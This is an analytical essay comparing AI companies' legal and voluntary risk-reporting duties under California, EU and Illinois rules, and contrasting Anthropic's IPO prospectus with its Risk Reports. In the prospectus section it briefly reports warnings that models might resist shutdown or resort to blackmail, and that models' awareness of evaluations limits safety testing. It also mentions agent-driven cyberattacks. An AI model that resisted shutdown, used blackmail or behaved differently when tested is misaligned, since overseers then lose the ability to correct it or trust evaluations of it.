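| Confidentiality | Summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | The AI Office must protect trade secrets; companies publish summaries where needed to deal with the risk | Companies may redact sensitive material in what they publish |
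| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These could add a lot, because under the duties in the table regulators rely mainly on what companies write about themselves. But their value depends on whether auditors check that a safeguard works or only that the company followed its own procedure for checking it. Anthropic already voluntarily commissions reviews of whether it followed its procedures, and such a review could easily have missed that the filters were off on its contractor platforms.

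California's summaries are the most useful of these documents for overseeing internal models, because a company may never write a system card for those models. They are also the hardest for outsiders to obtain, because public-records requests can't be used to get them. The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in the August report. Companies must summarise only the assessments they make, so a company that makes few has little to report, although its published framework must explain how it assesses internal use.

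Only a new model can trigger Anthropic's off-cycle updates, but the EU's rule can also require updates for existing models. OpenAI promises, in its description of how it follows the Code, to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The reason could be further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. A failed safeguard on an old model could therefore lead to an updated report for the regulator, even if the public had to wait for the next scheduled Risk Report.

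Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exception for an upcoming release saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. But if the release is delayed by three months, the regulator could have an old assessment of a model that many people are using, so OpenAI ought to reconsider as soon as it postpones a launch.

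The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A 3% fine on that would be about $138 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. For a company of this size, the embarrassment of a California fine matters more than the amount.

Federal law doesn't appear to have overridden any of the state duties so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI's legal framework from May 2026 and Anthropic's policy from July both treat SB 53 as binding. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, outsiders would depend even more on what companies publish by choice.

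### How companies separate law from policy

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document for legal duties and another for their voluntary policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework for the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law.

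The legal document is wider in some ways. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an AI agent acting without human supervision carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the legal document would cover it. The damage would be far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

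The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the subject is now back in a formal risk document, but it gets little attention there. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has set no capability tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

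OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, while its legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. When a change is major, the company presents it to the Safety and Security Committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes it with reasons within 30 days. The Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and a US subsidiary for complying with SB 53.

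Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate compliance frameworks. The framework Anthropic published in December 2025 for California's law also covers cyberattacks. The voluntary policy has no threshold for them, even though break-ins by Anthropic's models were among the year's most important incidents. Readers therefore can't rely on that policy alone to learn how Anthropic manages the risk of cyberattacks.

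Keeping the documents separate lets a company respond to a risk before any law mentions it, and change its own policy without rewriting a legal filing. But California requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, so an ambitious promise carries less legal risk in the voluntary document. OpenAI's legal framework sets firm dates, such as a review at least every 12 months, but its commitments on matters of judgement are much weaker. For instance, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input. A lawyer would probably recommend that word because it doesn't oblige the company to ask.

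OpenAI makes one useful commitment there that voluntary reports could copy. When it accepts a model's risks, it records its justification and reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the February rating on known weapons, Anthropic could have written, "This rating assumes that the filters run on every platform." An engineer who knew of an exception would then have known that it mattered to the rating.

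### Would confidential reports be more honest?

A company that expects critics, rivals and lawyers to read its risk report has reasons to be less candid. Staff may avoid calling a risk "high" if the word could later appear in a lawsuit. Keeping the report secret removes some of that pressure, but it also lets the company give weak reasons without anyone noticing. The dispute over how much to publish is partly about which of these problems is worse.

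Anthropic's August report shows that a company can be quite candid in public. In it, Anthropic disclosed the missing filters, a stronger unreleased model and doubts about its own tests. thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind. His favourable view of the August report assumed that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version can't verify that assumption.

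The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering offers a comparison. US securities law can make a company liable for leaving out a fact that matters to investors. If liability simply made companies keep quiet, the prospectus should contain little about the dangers of AI.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail.

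Some of the warnings are direct. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic, in an earlier draft of the filing, called models' awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. The company also admitted in the draft that it might discover unexpected capabilities only after it had released a model and serious incidents had occurred.

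thezvi nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was downplaying the danger quite a lot. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Mills called the warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. These views are compatible, because a company can mention an extraordinary danger and then say very little about it.

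An IPO filing is written for investors, who want to know what could reduce the value of their shares, so a disaster appears mainly as something that "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus, on the risks to everyone else. A Risk Report is fairly close to this idea, but it doesn't carry the same legal duties as a prospectus.

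Liability also gives lawyers a reason to mention every risk, but little reason to rank them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that such filings commonly contain long lists of risks. Anthropic's filing lists the risks that models could pass their flaws on to future models and that the company could lose key staff, but readers need the Risk Report to find out how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Even an estimate as rough as "low" is more useful for a decision than a long list of possible harms.

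Anthropic's prospectus is sometimes a better source than its risk policy for facts that an outsider can check. It describes a single share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The risk policy states when the trust must approve a report or a reviewer. It omits that others could overrule the trust, which matters to anyone who relies on the trust as a check on the company's executives.

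The draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Wang and Soni saw included no figure for safety spending, but the company had announced earlier that month that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. That week may not be typical, but critics can compare the figure with later ones.

The prospectus and the Risk Report have different authors, readers and purposes, any of which could explain the differences between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability. It does suggest that legal duties work well for clear-cut facts, such as ownership and dates, and less well for a company's uncertain judgement about a catastrophe. A company that fears being sued over such a judgement may hide it among hundreds of other warnings rather than leave it out.

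Anthropic may become more guarded in its Risk Reports once its shares are trading. Investors who lost money after a disaster could search old reports for statements they could call misleading, such as the February rating for known weapons, which assumed that filters were running everywhere. Signs of this would be Anthropic disclosing fewer errors unprompted, or giving vaguer reasons for its ratings, in the first report after the share sale.

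California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A risk team that records its evidence and doubts can therefore better defend a rating that turns out to be wrong. Deleting those doubts on legal advice could make the company harder to defend.

Outsiders may not know whether a company has made a confidential report. In a follow-up letter about the cybersecurity incidents, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about what it had disclosed to any government body. Customers and journalists have little chance of finding out if a member of Congress has to write twice.

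Companies would be less tempted to leave out bad news if they decided what to publish before knowing the results. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour in addition to its system cards, with "clear criteria" for what it reports and when. The criteria will be most useful if they are public, because readers can then ask about findings that should have been published but weren't.

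Regulators that receive a company's confidential summary could compare it with the company's public report and announce whether the two give the same level of risk for the same models, without revealing anything confidential. A company could still be wrong in both documents, but it would find it harder to reassure the public about a danger it had disclosed to the government.
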